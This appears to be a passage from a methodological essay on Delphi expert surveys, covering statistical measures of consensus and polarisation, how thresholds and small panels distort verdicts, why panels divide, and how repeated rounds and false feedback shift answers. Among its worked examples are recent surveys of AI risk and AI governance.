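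consensus = 1 + Σ p × log₂(1 − |x − mean| / scale width)

Here p is the share of the panel that chose grade x, and the width of a scale from 1 to 5 is 4. In the polarised set, 80 per cent of answers lie two points from the mean, where log₂(1 − 2/4) is −1. The other 20 per cent lie one point away, where log₂(1 − 1/4) is about −0.415. The result is 1 − 0.8 − 0.083, or about 0.12. Scores range from 0 for a panel split evenly between the two ends of the scale to 1 for a unanimous panel.

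Tastle and Tastle also propose a "strength of consensus", which measures distance from "strongly agree" instead of from the mean. It scores the polarised, flat and central sets at 0.51, 0.54 and 0.57. These scores are close because the measure combines how much the panel agrees with the statement and how alike its answers are, so it is of little use for finding divided panels.

Van der Eijk's coefficient is calculated without a mean. It is usually called the agreement coefficient, but it measures consensus. According to Ruedin's *agreement*, the manual page for a program that calculates it, the coefficient is 1 for a perfect single peak, 0 for a flat distribution and −1 for a perfect split between two peaks. The calculation divides the bar chart of answers into horizontal layers, scores each layer and averages the scores, weighted by the number of answers in each layer.

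The central set has three layers:

- The bottom layer takes two answers from every grade, ten in all, and scores 0 because it is flat.
- The middle layer takes four answers from each of grades 2, 3 and 4, twelve in all. It scores 0.5 because it covers three neighbouring grades out of five.
- The top layer has the remaining 18 answers, all at grade 3, and scores 1.

The coefficient is (10 × 0 + 12 × 0.5 + 18 × 1) / 40 = 0.60. A layer with a gap in the middle can score below zero, which is why the polarised set scores −0.66. According to R-Forge, which hosts the program, the coefficient doesn't show which grade is the most common.

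These measures can still miss a split between two moderate camps. If 20 people answer 2 and 20 answer 4, half the panel disagrees with the statement and half agrees. The standard deviation is 1, Tastle and Wierman's consensus is 0.58 and van der Eijk's coefficient is 0.17. By all three measures, this panel is less divided than the flat one. That ranking is reasonable if the distance between opinions matters most, but misleading if the organisers want to know whether there are two sides.

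### Looking for two peaks

The bimodality coefficient is meant to detect whether answers split into two groups. It is (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis, where skewness measures how lopsided the answers are and kurtosis measures how much of their variation comes from a few extreme ones. Two equal groups produce no skewness and very low kurtosis, so the coefficient is high. Analysts usually take a value above 0.555 as a sign that the answers have two peaks.

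That cut-off is 5/9, the value for answers spread evenly along a continuous scale, where the kurtosis is 1.8. Answers spread evenly over five separate grades have a kurtosis of 1.7, so the flat set scores 1/1.7, or 0.59. It passes the test for two peaks without having any. (A common correction for small samples lowers the score to 0.52, but with 400 equally flat answers the corrected score would be 0.58 and would pass.)

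The coefficient correctly identifies the panel split between 2 and 4 as divided, with the maximum score of 1. But every panel that uses exactly two grades also scores 1, including one in which 39 people answer 5 and one answers 4.

In their simulation, Birko and colleagues looked for clusters directly. They found the run of three neighbouring grades with the most answers, then counted another run as a second cluster if it held a large enough fraction of that number, which they suggest should be at least one half. The analyst has to choose both the width of the runs and the fraction, and the result depends on these choices. With runs of two grades on a five-point scale, even the flat set has two clusters. On such a short scale, it is easier to print the five counts, which show the polarised, flat and central patterns at a glance.

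### Kendall's W for rankings

Some surveys ask respondents to put technologies in order instead of grading them. Kendall's W measures how similar the orders are. Suppose m respondents rank n technologies. The analyst adds up the ranks each technology received, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average:

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

If three respondents rank three technologies in the same order, the rank totals are 3, 6 and 9. Their average is 6, so S is 9 + 0 + 9 = 18 and W is 12 × 18 / (9 × 24) = 1.

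Suppose 10 respondents rank the technologies A, B, C and another 10 rank them C, B, A. Each technology's ranks add up to 40, so W is 0. W would also typically be close to 0 if all 20 people ranked at random, but here each group has a W of 1 on its own. Organisers who suspect that insiders and outsiders disagree should therefore calculate W for each group as well as for the whole panel.

A statistically significant W can also be very small. If 40 people rank ten technologies, a W of 0.05 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. This is evidence that their rankings have something in common, but it may be very little.

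### Rules that look for opposition

RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method for judging when medical procedures are appropriate. Nine panellists typically rate a procedure from 1 to 9, and the method classes the panel as in disagreement if at least three answer between 1 and 3 and at least three answer between 7 and 9. The ratings 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8, 9 and the ratings 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 both have a median of 5, but only the first set counts as disagreement.

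The rule also applies when the median is high. If the answers are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, the median of 7 would normally make the procedure "appropriate", but the three low ratings make it "uncertain". An agreement ranking could use a similar rule to flag technologies that score well despite serious opposition. The rule also classes a panel with one answer at each grade from 1 to 9 as in disagreement, so it doesn't identify polarisation specifically.

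For larger panels, the method can use the range between the 30th and 70th percentiles. The panel disagrees if this range is wider than a limit, which is 2.35 points when the range is centred on 5 and rises to 6.85 when it is centred on 2 or 8. A range that crosses the middle of the scale is therefore more likely to count as disagreement than an equally wide range on one side.

Some Delphi studies limit opposition in other ways. *The FIGO ovulatory disorders classification system* (Munro, Balen and colleagues, 2022) required a mean of at least 7 on a nine-point scale, with no more than 15 per cent of answers between 1 and 3. It rounded means between 6.5 and 7 up to 7, so a statement could pass with a mean below the range defined as agreement. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (Ng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) required 80 per cent of answers to fall in the same third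 of a nine-point scale, either top or bottom, which limits opponents to 20 per cent.

### How a threshold can reverse the verdict

Most studies use a simpler rule and declare consensus when a fixed percentage of the panel agrees. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, a review of 287 studies, found cut-offs from 40 to 100 per cent, with a median of 75. Only 36 per cent of the studies reported setting their definition of consensus in advance, and 61 per cent didn't say when they had set it. Organisers who choose a threshold after seeing the answers can decide whether the panel counts as having reached consensus. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences*, an overview of earlier reviews, cites one that found 11 different statistical definitions of consensus. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, roughly a quarter of studies don't define it.

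These percentage rules usually measure agreement with the statement. In the central set, 60 per cent of the panel gave exactly the same answer, but only 20 per cent agreed with the statement, so the set fails all but the most lenient rules.

Even for a popular statement, whether the answers count as consensus can depend on the rule. Suppose seven people answer 1, twelve answer 4 and 21 answer 5, so that 82.5 per cent agree. The interquartile range is 1, which counts as consensus under a common rule for five-point scales. The statement also meets the standard in *Towards a standardised definition of full-time culture*, a Norwegian study protocol that requires 80 per cent agreement and a median of at least 4. It misses the 85 per cent threshold in *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults*, a British study. *Vietnamese Consensus on the Structure and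 Content of Asthma Action Plan* requires more than 80 per cent agreement and fewer than 10 per cent who strongly disagree, so the statement fails there too, because 17.5 per cent strongly disagree. The Vietnamese rule is the most informative of these for a ranking, because organisers who used it would notice the seven opponents.

In a small panel, one person's answer can decide whether an item meets a percentage threshold. Kuo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Delphi study to elicit expert consensus around decision-making*, asked 34 neurologists which early signs lead them to suspect Friedreich ataxia, a rare genetic disease. A sign counted as influential if at least 75 per cent of them ranked it first or second. Difficulty in walking met the threshold with 28 votes. Poor balance, with 25 votes (74 per cent), missed it by one vote, although both signs had a mean rank of 1.8.

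The same rule made consensus almost unavoidable for other signs. A sign also counted as a consensus item, labelled "non-influential", if no more than 25 per cent of the panel put it in their top two. The panel had only 68 top-two votes to share among 18 signs, so at most seven signs could get the nine votes needed to avoid this category. At least 11 signs would therefore reach "consensus" however the neurologists voted.

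A panel can also fail to reach consensus without being polarised. Kuo and colleagues also asked the neurologists to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to use various tests before genetic confirmation of the disease. X-rays had a median of 3 and an interquartile range of 28, just above the limit of 25 for consensus. Glucose screening had a median of 63 and an interquartile range of 99. The results table marks both "No" for consensus, although most of the panel thought they were unlikely to use X-rays, while the panel was deeply split over glucose screening.

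A study's summary can also report consensus where the study's own rule was not met. *Investigating depression in multiple sclerosis* (Bruno, Dolcetti and colleagues, 2025) defined consensus as at least 66 per cent of 51 experts agreeing with a statement, or at least 75 per cent disagreeing. It reports consensus on all 32 statements, but one had 43 per cent support and another had 59 per cent, so neither could have met either threshold.

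The length of the scale also affects how much consensus a study finds. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75 per cent cut-off. The nine-point scale produced the most consensus and the five-point scale the least. The definitions of consensus covered different numbers of grades, so the results could have differed even if the experts' opinions were the same.

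### The 2026 survey of AI risks

Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI risks used a stricter rule for some questions and no threshold for others. They recruited experts in 37 countries through invitations, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and a public form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The online rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

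For each risk they knew, the experts rated on five-point scales how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 industries were, and how responsible each kind of actor was for dealing with the risk. According to the main text, Saeri and colleagues declared consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent equalled it. This rule measures how alike the answers are, so a panel can reach consensus that an actor is only moderately vulnerable.

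However, the supplement requires only more than 50 per cent of answers to be on the median, and the chart captions mention only the 90 per cent condition. These differences could affect borderline results such as the central set, in which exactly 90 per cent of answers lie within one point of the median and exactly 60 per cent are on it. This set fails the rule in the main text but passes the other two.

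Saeri and colleagues found consensus in 81 per cent of the cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable" (5) but only 14 per cent of those where it was "moderately vulnerable" (3). They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable, but part of the difference may come from the consensus rule itself. If the median is 5, at least half the answers must be 5, which is already most of the 60 per cent needed for consensus. A median of 3 doesn't require so many answers to match it. In the flat set, only 20 per cent do. The rule also has an opposite effect, because "within one point" covers three grades around a median of 3 but only two at a median of 5. The data are public, so other researchers could check how much of the difference remains under van der Eijk's coefficient.

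For severity, each expert distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, once for a future without additional safeguards and once for a future with practical, cost-effective ones. Saeri and colleagues averaged these distributions and reported the result without declaring consensus. This preserves much more information than a single grade, but the average still mixes each expert's own uncertainty with differences between experts. An average of 20 per cent for catastrophe could mean that every expert gives it a 20 per cent chance, or that a fifth of them are certain of it and the rest rule it out.

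The published confidence intervals show how precisely the survey measured each average, but they also allow a rough estimate of how much the experts differed. Experts gave an average probability of 21.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4) that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 without additional safeguards. If all 120 experts who claimed expertise in this risk answered, their probabilities had a standard deviation of about 27 points. Nobody can answer below zero, so with a spread that large, some experts must have given probabilities close to 50 per cent or higher. This fits Saeri and colleagues' remark that experts differed sharply over catastrophic outcomes.

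### What small panels cannot detect

Many panels are much smaller than this. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* cites a review in which the median panel had 17 members. If one in ten experts in a field strongly opposes a technology, a random panel of 17 has a 17 per cent chance of including none of them and a 32 per cent chance of including exactly one. In almost half of such panels, the opposition is missing or consists of one person who looks like an outlier. Even with 34 people, the size of the smallest group in the AI survey, this would happen about 13 per cent of the time.

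Percentage thresholds are similarly unreliable in small panels. The median first-round panel in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* had 31 members. If 70 per cent of a large field agrees with a statement, a random panel of 31 will reach a 75 per cent threshold about a quarter of the time. Some organisers respond by raising the threshold, as the British study did, which makes false consensus less likely but doesn't bring in the missing opponents. Small panels also can't meet every percentage exactly. In *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals*, the 70 per cent rule required 12 of the 16 first-round members, or 75 per cent, because 11 would have been just under 69 per cent.

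In *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024) measured how well small panels reproduce the results of large ones. They resampled three health surveys with 175 to 553 participants, much as Yoshida and colleagues had done with the newborn-health survey. Samples of 20 people matched the full panel's median on 68 per cent of items, samples of 40 on 76 per cent and samples of 60 on about 81 per cent. On average, about the same number of items reached consensus at every sample size, but the number varied more between small samples. Matching a median is easier than detecting a split, since a polarised panel and a central one can have the same median.

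In *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005) used resampling to expand the answers of 23 experts into larger artificial samples. Manyara and colleagues cite the study as finding stable results with as few as 23 people. But these experts had similar training, and resampling could not add opinions that the panel lacked.

Small panels are even less able to show whether a division is between insiders and outsiders. With an expected 20 participants, the Norwegian protocol rules out meaningful comparisons between subgroups. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* cites advice to compare groups only when each has 15 to 20 members. A panel of 40 is larger than most, but if a quarter of its members are insiders, it has only ten of them, too few by this standard.

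## Why a panel's answers divide

A panel can divide evenly because half its members expect a technology and half do not, or because they all expect the same thing but half read the statement differently. The ratings can be identical in both cases, so the organisers have to find the cause in comments, self-ratings and follow-up questions.

### Statements that people read differently

A statement that makes two claims, such as the Japanese one on cancer screening and survival rates, can split a panel even when its members hold the same view of each claim. Some respondents will disagree with the statement because they doubt one claim, while others will agree with it because they care more about the other claim.

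Vague terms also divide a panel's answers. GESIS (2019), a German social-science institute, advises against words such as "recently" and "considerably" because respondents may interpret them differently. It also warns that some people may take "cultural events" to mean only the theatre and others only pop concerts. In technology surveys, "widespread use" is just as open to interpretation.

The clearest sign that a statement's wording has divided a panel is that people who gave opposite ratings describe the same future in their comments. Researchers can test this by splitting the statement or defining the unclear term and asking again. If the new answers are alike, the wording caused the division. In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff, Murray Turoff recommends splitting any statement of the form "A and B" but keeping "if A then B" statements, which can be useful. He also suggests trying out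 the questionnaire on colleagues who did not help write it.

*Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey in which 110 experts judged how Covid-19 would affect European football. Two researchers sorted the comments by type, and one type was misunderstandings. The paper also recommends reading what outliers wrote, since an extreme answer may come from a misreading. If it does, the paper suggests either removing the respondent or checking whether the statement is clear. Checking the statement is safer, because other people may have misread it without giving an unusual answer.

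Respondents can misread the instructions too. *Governing rapid technological change*, the survey on European AI policy, asked experts to rate the importance of five aspects of AI governance from 1 to 5. Some ranked the aspects instead, using each number once, and the researchers left the question out of their results.

### Vague wording can also hide a division

Salancik, Wenger and Helfer used forecasts about computers to study how the length of a statement affects consensus. Linstone and Turoff report that the panel's forecast dates agreed most closely for statements of 20 to 25 words. Non-experts agreed more as statements got longer, while experts reached very high consensus on statements of moderate length but very low consensus on long ones. Extra words may give non-experts information they need but give experts more details to dispute. The longer statements may also have described more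 complicated technologies.

In a much larger study, *Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys*, Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2021) analysed 32,000 observations, which came from 33 Delphi studies with almost 2,000 experts, according to Steinbeis-SIBE's *Meta study on the Delphi method published*. They found instead that abstract language and long questions led to less extreme answers that varied less. The results may differ because respondents who find a statement confusing can choose the middle of a rating scale, while a question about dates has no middle.

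If Markmann and colleagues are right, a vague statement can produce consensus that a clear one would not. This probably happened in the European survey, which asked how great the risks of AI would be over the next two decades. The answers had a median of 4 out of 5 and an interquartile range of 0, but the comments showed that some experts were thinking of harm to society in the near or medium term and others of long-term threats to human survival. Organisers should therefore read the comments even on statements that seem to have consensus.

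### Different assumptions about policy

Panelists can also disagree about a technology because they assume different funding or regulation. Their comments include phrases such as "if the subsidies continue" or "provided that regulators approve it".

Suppose two chemists both give a new battery an 80 per cent chance of success with subsidies and a 20 per cent chance without them. One thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the subsidies will continue, and the other thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Their overall probabilities are:

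- 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74 per cent
- 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 per cent

If two panelists have identical views of the battery but only one assumes there will be subsidies, one would probably agree with the statement and the other disagree. A survey can test for this by asking for separate answers with and without subsidies. If the panel is still divided under each condition, its members disagree about the technology itself or about what the subsidies would achieve.

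### Divisions between groups and within them

The organisers can check whether insiders disagree with outsiders by plotting the two groups' answers separately. If each group's answers form a single peak, but in a different place, the division is between the groups. If the insiders' answers still form two peaks, the insiders probably belong to rival schools of thought.

Comparing averages can miss such a split, and it produces more false positives as the number of comparisons grows. Beiderbeck and colleagues tested for differences between four occupational groups on 15 statements. Four groups make six pairs, so comparing every pair on every statement takes 90 tests. Chance alone would make four or five of these significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

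Rival schools of thought are harder to find because the questionnaire seldom asks which school people belong to. The organisers can ask panellists who work in the field which approach they work on, or look for people who give similar answers across many statements. Beiderbeck and colleagues suggest that grouping people by their answers might reveal groups such as technology optimists. If the same people are hopeful about every technology, their disagreement with the rest of the panel probably has more to do with temperament than with the technology in question.

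### Different values

Asking panelists to rate likelihood and desirability separately can show whether they are divided over values. If their likelihood ratings are similar but their desirability ratings differ, they have similar expectations but want different outcomes.

One statement in the European survey comes close to this. It said that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger and more capable AI models within the next few years. Only three of 22 experts thought this likely or very likely. But of the 21 who rated its desirability, ten wanted such restrictions, five did not and six were neutral.

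Panelists can disagree about desirability even when they share the same values. Two people may both want AI to be safe but disagree about whether restrictions would make it safer. Turoff thought a policy survey should find out whether people disagree because they lack information about the consequences or because they have different interests. Asking panelists what they expect the restrictions to achieve would help to distinguish these two reasons.

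### What a middle answer means

People may choose 3 on a five-point scale for different reasons. A chemist may know of strong evidence on both sides. Another respondent may not care, a third may know nothing about the subject, and a fourth may decline to take a position because the question seems badly worded. Their answers count equally in the average, although only the chemist's is a considered judgment that the outcome is uncertain.

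If a statement gets many middle answers and low self-ratings, the likely cause is lack of knowledge. The organisers can test this by adding a "don't know" option and seeing how many people choose it instead of the middle. However, people who know little may also guess, which would scatter their answers across the scale.

Turoff's solution was to remove the neutral grade but always offer "no judgment". A neutral answer contributes little to a policy debate, and Turoff wanted to make people think until they could take a side. This works less well for forecasts, because someone who finds the evidence evenly balanced has no accurate answer to give. In the earlier central distribution, 24 of 40 people answer 3, six choose 2 and six choose 4. If the organisers remove the middle grade and the 24 divide equally between 2 and 4, the chart will show 18 people at each. The panel will seem to have two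 camps, although nobody has changed their mind. For forecasts, it is usually better to keep the middle grade and add "don't know".

### One statement from first reading to verdict

In a hypothetical survey, 40 people, ten of them insiders, rate the statement "by 2035, solid-state batteries will be affordable and in widespread use in cars". The ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale. The comments show that some people judged the price and others the number of cars. Respondents also took "widespread" to mean anything from a tenth of new cars to most cars on the road, and many of their forecasts depended on subsidies. The organisers therefore replace the statement with three clearer ones for the second round.

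| Statement about 2035 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original statement | 16 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| The batteries cost no more than conventional ones | 22 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A tenth of new cars have them, if subsidies end in 2030 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A tenth of new cars have them, if subsidies continue | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 16 |
| Same statement, insiders only | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
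| Same statement, outsiders only | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 13 |

Most of the panel now disagrees with both the statement about cost and the one about sales without subsidies. On sales with subsidies, 28 people agree and ten disagree. Five insiders expect the batteries to reach a tenth of new cars and five do not. None of them answered 3, so their average of 3.0 reflects a split rather than indecision. The outsiders' average is about 4.0.

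The insiders' comments show that they split over materials. The five doubters think that factories cannot make thin ceramic layers without cracks, while the other five work on a softer material that they believe existing machines can handle. Different wishes do not explain the split, since all ten want the technology to succeed. Lack of knowledge is also an unlikely cause, because they all gave their own expertise the top rating.

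The organisers can report that the panel expects the batteries to remain more expensive than conventional ones and to sell poorly without subsidies. They should also report that outsiders are generally optimistic about sales with subsidies, while insiders disagree about manufacturing. Ten insiders are too few to show how common each view is in the field. Everyone saw the first-round results before answering again, and some people may have changed their answers because of them. Giving the old statement to a random half of the panel would separate this effect from the effect of the new wording.

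### The policy Delphi

Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 for questions on which there are "no experts, only informed advocates and referees". Earlier Delphi surveys were mostly meant to produce consensus among similar experts on technical subjects. A policy Delphi is meant to draw out the strongest opposing arguments and present them to decision-makers. It may involve 10 to 50 people and can help prepare for a committee's work.

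The respondents first settle what the issue is and list the options. They then take initial positions, give their reasons, judge one another's reasons and reconsider the options. Turoff thought this would take five rounds, but most organisers manage with three or four by preparing the obvious issues and options themselves. Respondents rate each option for desirability and feasibility, and each argument for importance and validity. Someone can therefore rate an argument as false but important because other people believe it. After a vote, the organisers point out items with polarised or flat distributions and ask for more comments on them.

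In 1970, RAND and the US Office of Emergency Preparedness used this approach for civil defence. Respondents chose between "should" and "should not" in some statements and wrote the best arguments they could for the different sides. They received about 70 items in the first round and produced roughly eight times as much material. Turoff noticed that people with strong views often first assume that their opponents have not understood the problem. They start to consider the other side's arguments carefully only in the third round, when their opponents have still not given way.

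### The European survey of AI governance

*Governing rapid technological change* reports a policy Delphi run between April and June 2024. The researchers first invited 203 experts. In all, 29 took part, with 22 answering the first round, 19 the second and 12 both. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-profit organisations. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second, which may partly explain why 80 per cent of the second-round panel opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation.

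Each rating question had a box for written reasons. The researchers measured consensus by the share of the panel that chose either of the two neighbouring grades with the most answers. They called consensus low if this share was above 60 per cent, medium above 70 per cent and high above 80 per cent. They then read the comments alongside the ratings to find opposing views and questions whose wording had caused problems.

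This consensus rule can mislead when one of the two grades is neutral. The statement about restricting AI models counted as "high consensus: neutral to unlikely" because nine experts answered "neutral" and nine "unlikely". The nine who answered "neutral" may have thought the chances were even or had no idea, but the rule groups them with the nine who made a definite forecast.

Asking separately about probability and desirability was more informative. The panel rated robust global AI governance by the end of the decade 4.38 on average for desirability but only 2.91 for probability. Citizen panels and similar bodies in the EU averaged 4.14 and 2.82. These gaps do not rule out desirability bias, since the experts who most wanted these developments may still have given them the highest probability ratings.

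The ranking questions worked badly. In one, 21 experts ranked five priorities, and the researchers added up the ranks, so a lower total meant a higher priority. Transparent, fair and trustworthy AI came first with 59 points, and citizen participation came last with 66. If every priority had been equally popular, each would have scored 63. Kendall's W for these totals is about 0.006, so the experts had almost no agreement on the order. The researchers suggest that citizen participation came last because of doubts about feasibility, but the differences between the totals are too small to justify an explanation.

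The top priority also divided the experts most. Its interquartile range was 4, so at least a quarter of them ranked it first and at least a quarter ranked it last. They may really have disagreed, or some may have ranked the list backwards, since 1 was the best rank in the ranking but the lowest grade in the rating questions. Respondents said some rankings were difficult, and the researchers used only ratings in the second round.

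The second-round question with the largest spread in ratings was about a new scientific body on AI. It gave two examples, a counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and a "CERN for AI". The climate panel reviews existing research, while CERN runs a physics laboratory, so a respondent could easily want one and not the other. Asking about each separately would show whether this caused the division.

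The researchers did not show the panel the full results of the first round and added seven new people for the second. This brought in more opinions, as a policy Delphi should, but the study cannot show whether the experts persuaded one another.

### Noise or a finding

In its almanac experiments, RAND treated disagreement mainly as noise around a correct answer. On this view, the organisers should try to reduce the spread, or at least average it out.

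Dalkey recognised that this reasoning might not apply to value judgments, such as how much weight a company should give each of its objectives. In the 1969 report, Dalkey proposed ways to test whether a group is estimating a single answer. The group's answers should move closer together after feedback, and a similar group should reach similar results. The distribution of answers should also be "reasonable", which excludes flat and U-shaped distributions, so either shape is evidence against the group estimating a single answer.

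A forecast has a right answer even when the panel is divided. Solid-state batteries will either reach a tenth of new cars by 2035 or not. But a U-shaped distribution of answers suggests that the experts are not making random errors around a shared estimate, so the median can be a poor summary. For the original battery statement, the median was 3, an answer nobody gave.

Turoff, like Beiderbeck and colleagues, treats disagreement as a result worth reporting. The football survey ended after eight weeks without consensus on every statement, and its researchers considered this a valid outcome. D. Sam Scheele, another contributor to Linstone and Turoff, argued that repeated rounds push people so strongly towards agreement that organisers should deliberately introduce ambiguities and disruptions. Provocative questions may well bring out new arguments, but organisers should keep them separate from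 the statements they intend to rank, because nobody can tell what a rating of an ambiguous statement means.

Whether averaging a panel's answers is useful depends on why the panel is divided. Averaging many people's guesses can cancel out some of their errors, but it cannot settle whether a factory can make ceramic layers without cracks. If five experts say yes and five say no, the average describes neither group's view.

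## What repeated rounds do to the answers

Answers in a Delphi survey are usually closer together in the last round than in the first. This consensus is weaker evidence than the same consensus would be in the first round. If 30 of 40 people give the same date before seeing anyone else's answer, each has reached it separately, though they may have read the same journals. If they give the same date in a later round, some may have chosen it because the others did.

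The earlier panel of nine gave dates from 2028 to 2060, with a median of 2035. Suppose each member sees this median and moves halfway towards it without learning anything new about the technology. The range covering the middle half of the dates shrinks from nine years to four and a half. The median is still 2035, so it is as far from the actual arrival date as it was before. Someone who judged the forecast by its spread would think it had become twice as precise.

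Convergence can also be a good sign, if people change their answers because they see something in the results that they had overlooked. To find out whether this is happening, researchers have to check whether the answers become more accurate as they converge.

### The pull of the median

In RAND's almanac experiments, the experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could check whether a second round made the answers more accurate. Dalkey reports that between the first and second rounds the group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed equally accurate on 80. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as worsened. The second round therefore improved accuracy only modestly, while the spread of the answers shrank a great deal.

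The further a student's first answer lay from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the larger the change tended to be. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the true answer changed their answers more. Dalkey concluded that the median influenced the changes much more strongly than the true answer did.

Movement towards the median cannot improve the median by itself. If everyone moved onto it, consensus would be perfect but the group's answer would be the same as before. Dalkey explained the improvement by comparing the students who kept their first answers, whom he called holdouts, with those who changed. The holdouts tended to be near the median already, and their first answers were more accurate. When the less accurate students move towards the group's average, they pull that average towards the holdouts and therefore usually towards the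 truth.

For example, suppose a technology will arrive in 2040. Six holdouts expect it in 2038 on average, and four other respondents expect it in 2028, so the group's average is 2034. If the four move halfway to that average, they reach 2031 and the group's average rises to 2035.2. The gap between the camps falls by 30 per cent, from 10 years to 7, but the group's error falls by only 20 per cent, from 6 years to 4.8. If the technology arrives in 2030 instead, the holdouts are less accurate than the others, and the same movement increases the group's error from 4 years to 5.2.

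Convergence explains only part of the improvement. If it were the only process, holdouts who started out more accurate than their group would have remained so, but the number of questions on which the whole group beat its holdouts rose from 94 to 125. Some students must have changed their answers for better reasons than to match the median, perhaps because they remembered something relevant when they reconsidered the question.

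For a given spread of answers, the error was larger in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the groups had converged too much. On questions where a group was very accurate at first, its answers tended to get worse, since almost any change moved them away from the truth. He suggested that skipping the second round might be better for such questions, if organisers could identify them.

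RAND also tried to reduce the median's influence on respondents. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, told each respondent only their percentile in the group, which gave them no target to move towards. This worked no better than showing the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the usual feedback made the answers significantly more accurate, and respondents changed more of them. In another RAND experiment, students whose answers lay outside the middle half of the group's answers wrote down their reasons, and the whole group read a summary. This did not improve accuracy compared with a control group, possibly because students guessing at almanac figures had few good reasons to share, whereas experts on batteries might have better ones.

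### Who gives way

A second round gives respondents time to think again and information about the others' answers. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) lists these as separate components of Delphi, called iteration and controlled feedback. An organiser could separate their effects by asking a control group the same questions twice without showing it any results.

*Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) examined the roles of majority influence, expertise and confidence. If panellists follow the majority, they will do so even when it is wrong. If the less expert members give way, the panel will move towards those who know most. If the less confident give way, the panel will do so only when the confident members are also the knowledgeable ones, which RAND's weak correlations between self-ratings and accuracy make doubtful.

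Anonymity does not remove social pressure. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright reviewed social psychology research and found that pressures towards consensus remain in Delphi groups. They also warn that a panellist's confidence may signal status instead of expertise. In the multiple-choice experiment described in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants influenced one another substantially even though they saw only a summary of the group's answers before revising their own.

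In a chapter of Linstone and Turoff, Norman Mulgrave and Alex Ducanis describe a three-round Delphi with 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers. The most dogmatic students, as measured by a personality test, changed significantly more answers than the least dogmatic, although Mulgrave and Ducanis had expected the opposite. They suggest that dogmatic people look for an authority and that the group's median answer served as one. In the second round, the dogmatic students held on more firmly to their answers about schools, where they counted as experts, but this difference had disappeared by the third.

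### Experiments with false feedback

If a panel moves towards its median because the median carries useful information, an invented median should have little effect on people who know the subject. M. Scheibe, M. Skutsch and J. Schofer tested this with 21 members of a transport-planning class and reported the results in another chapter of Linstone and Turoff. The participants rated the importance of nine goals for a proposed transport link from 1 to 9. After the first round, the researchers secretly altered the chart for one goal, which was to keep down building and operating costs, so that the group seemed to value that goal much less than it did.

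In the second round, several participants lowered their ratings towards the false average. The researchers then showed them the true second-round results, which were closer to the original ratings than the false average was. In the third round the ratings rose most of the way back, but they stayed slightly lower to the end. The false chart influenced participants even though they were making value judgments, and each was presumably the best authority on their own opinion.

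Two groups of thirty US Air Force officers took part in a larger test with 30 factual statements. Each group received false statistics on a different half of the statements. The false statistics drew the answers towards the values the experimenter had chosen, and further rounds strengthened the effect. A similar test with value judgements had the same result. The officers' self-ratings also drifted towards the middle of the scale in later rounds, and those who saw false statistics became less confident overall. A self-rating collected after feedback may therefore partly measure the effect of the feedback.

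A survey run honestly can mislead its panel in a similar way. The median of a small first round may be off by several years through chance alone, and respondents can't tell such a median from a well-founded one. Larger and more recent surveys, such as Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI risks, also give respondents a group result they could follow. Consensus in the later rounds of such a survey is easier to interpret alongside the first-round answers.

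### Convergence in Japan's tenth survey

Technology experts answering a real survey seem to change their answers less than students in a laboratory. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds of NISTEP's tenth survey, held in 2014. Among people who answered both rounds, 96 per cent of importance ratings, 85 per cent of the dates for technical possibility and 82 per cent of the dates for use in society stayed the same. Respondents who changed a date moved towards the most common answer more than twice as often as away from it.

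These moves were enough to make the forecasts look more certain. The range covering the middle half of the dates narrowed for 38 per cent of topics and widened for 6 per cent when the question was about technical possibility, and narrowed for 48 per cent and widened for 9 per cent when it was about use in society. Some answers converged on round numbers. Many people who had answered 2020 moved to 2025, while more than nine in ten of those who had answered 2025 kept that answer.

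When respondents changed their minds about whether a technology would arrive at all, they almost always moved towards saying that it would. They changed 8 per cent of answers that a technology would never be technically possible to answers that it would be, but only 0.1 per cent changed in the other direction. They also changed about 12 per cent of "don't know" answers to "will be realised", and almost none to "will not be realised". The size of the majority is a more likely cause than anything the doubters learned from the results, because the survey showed them totals but no arguments.

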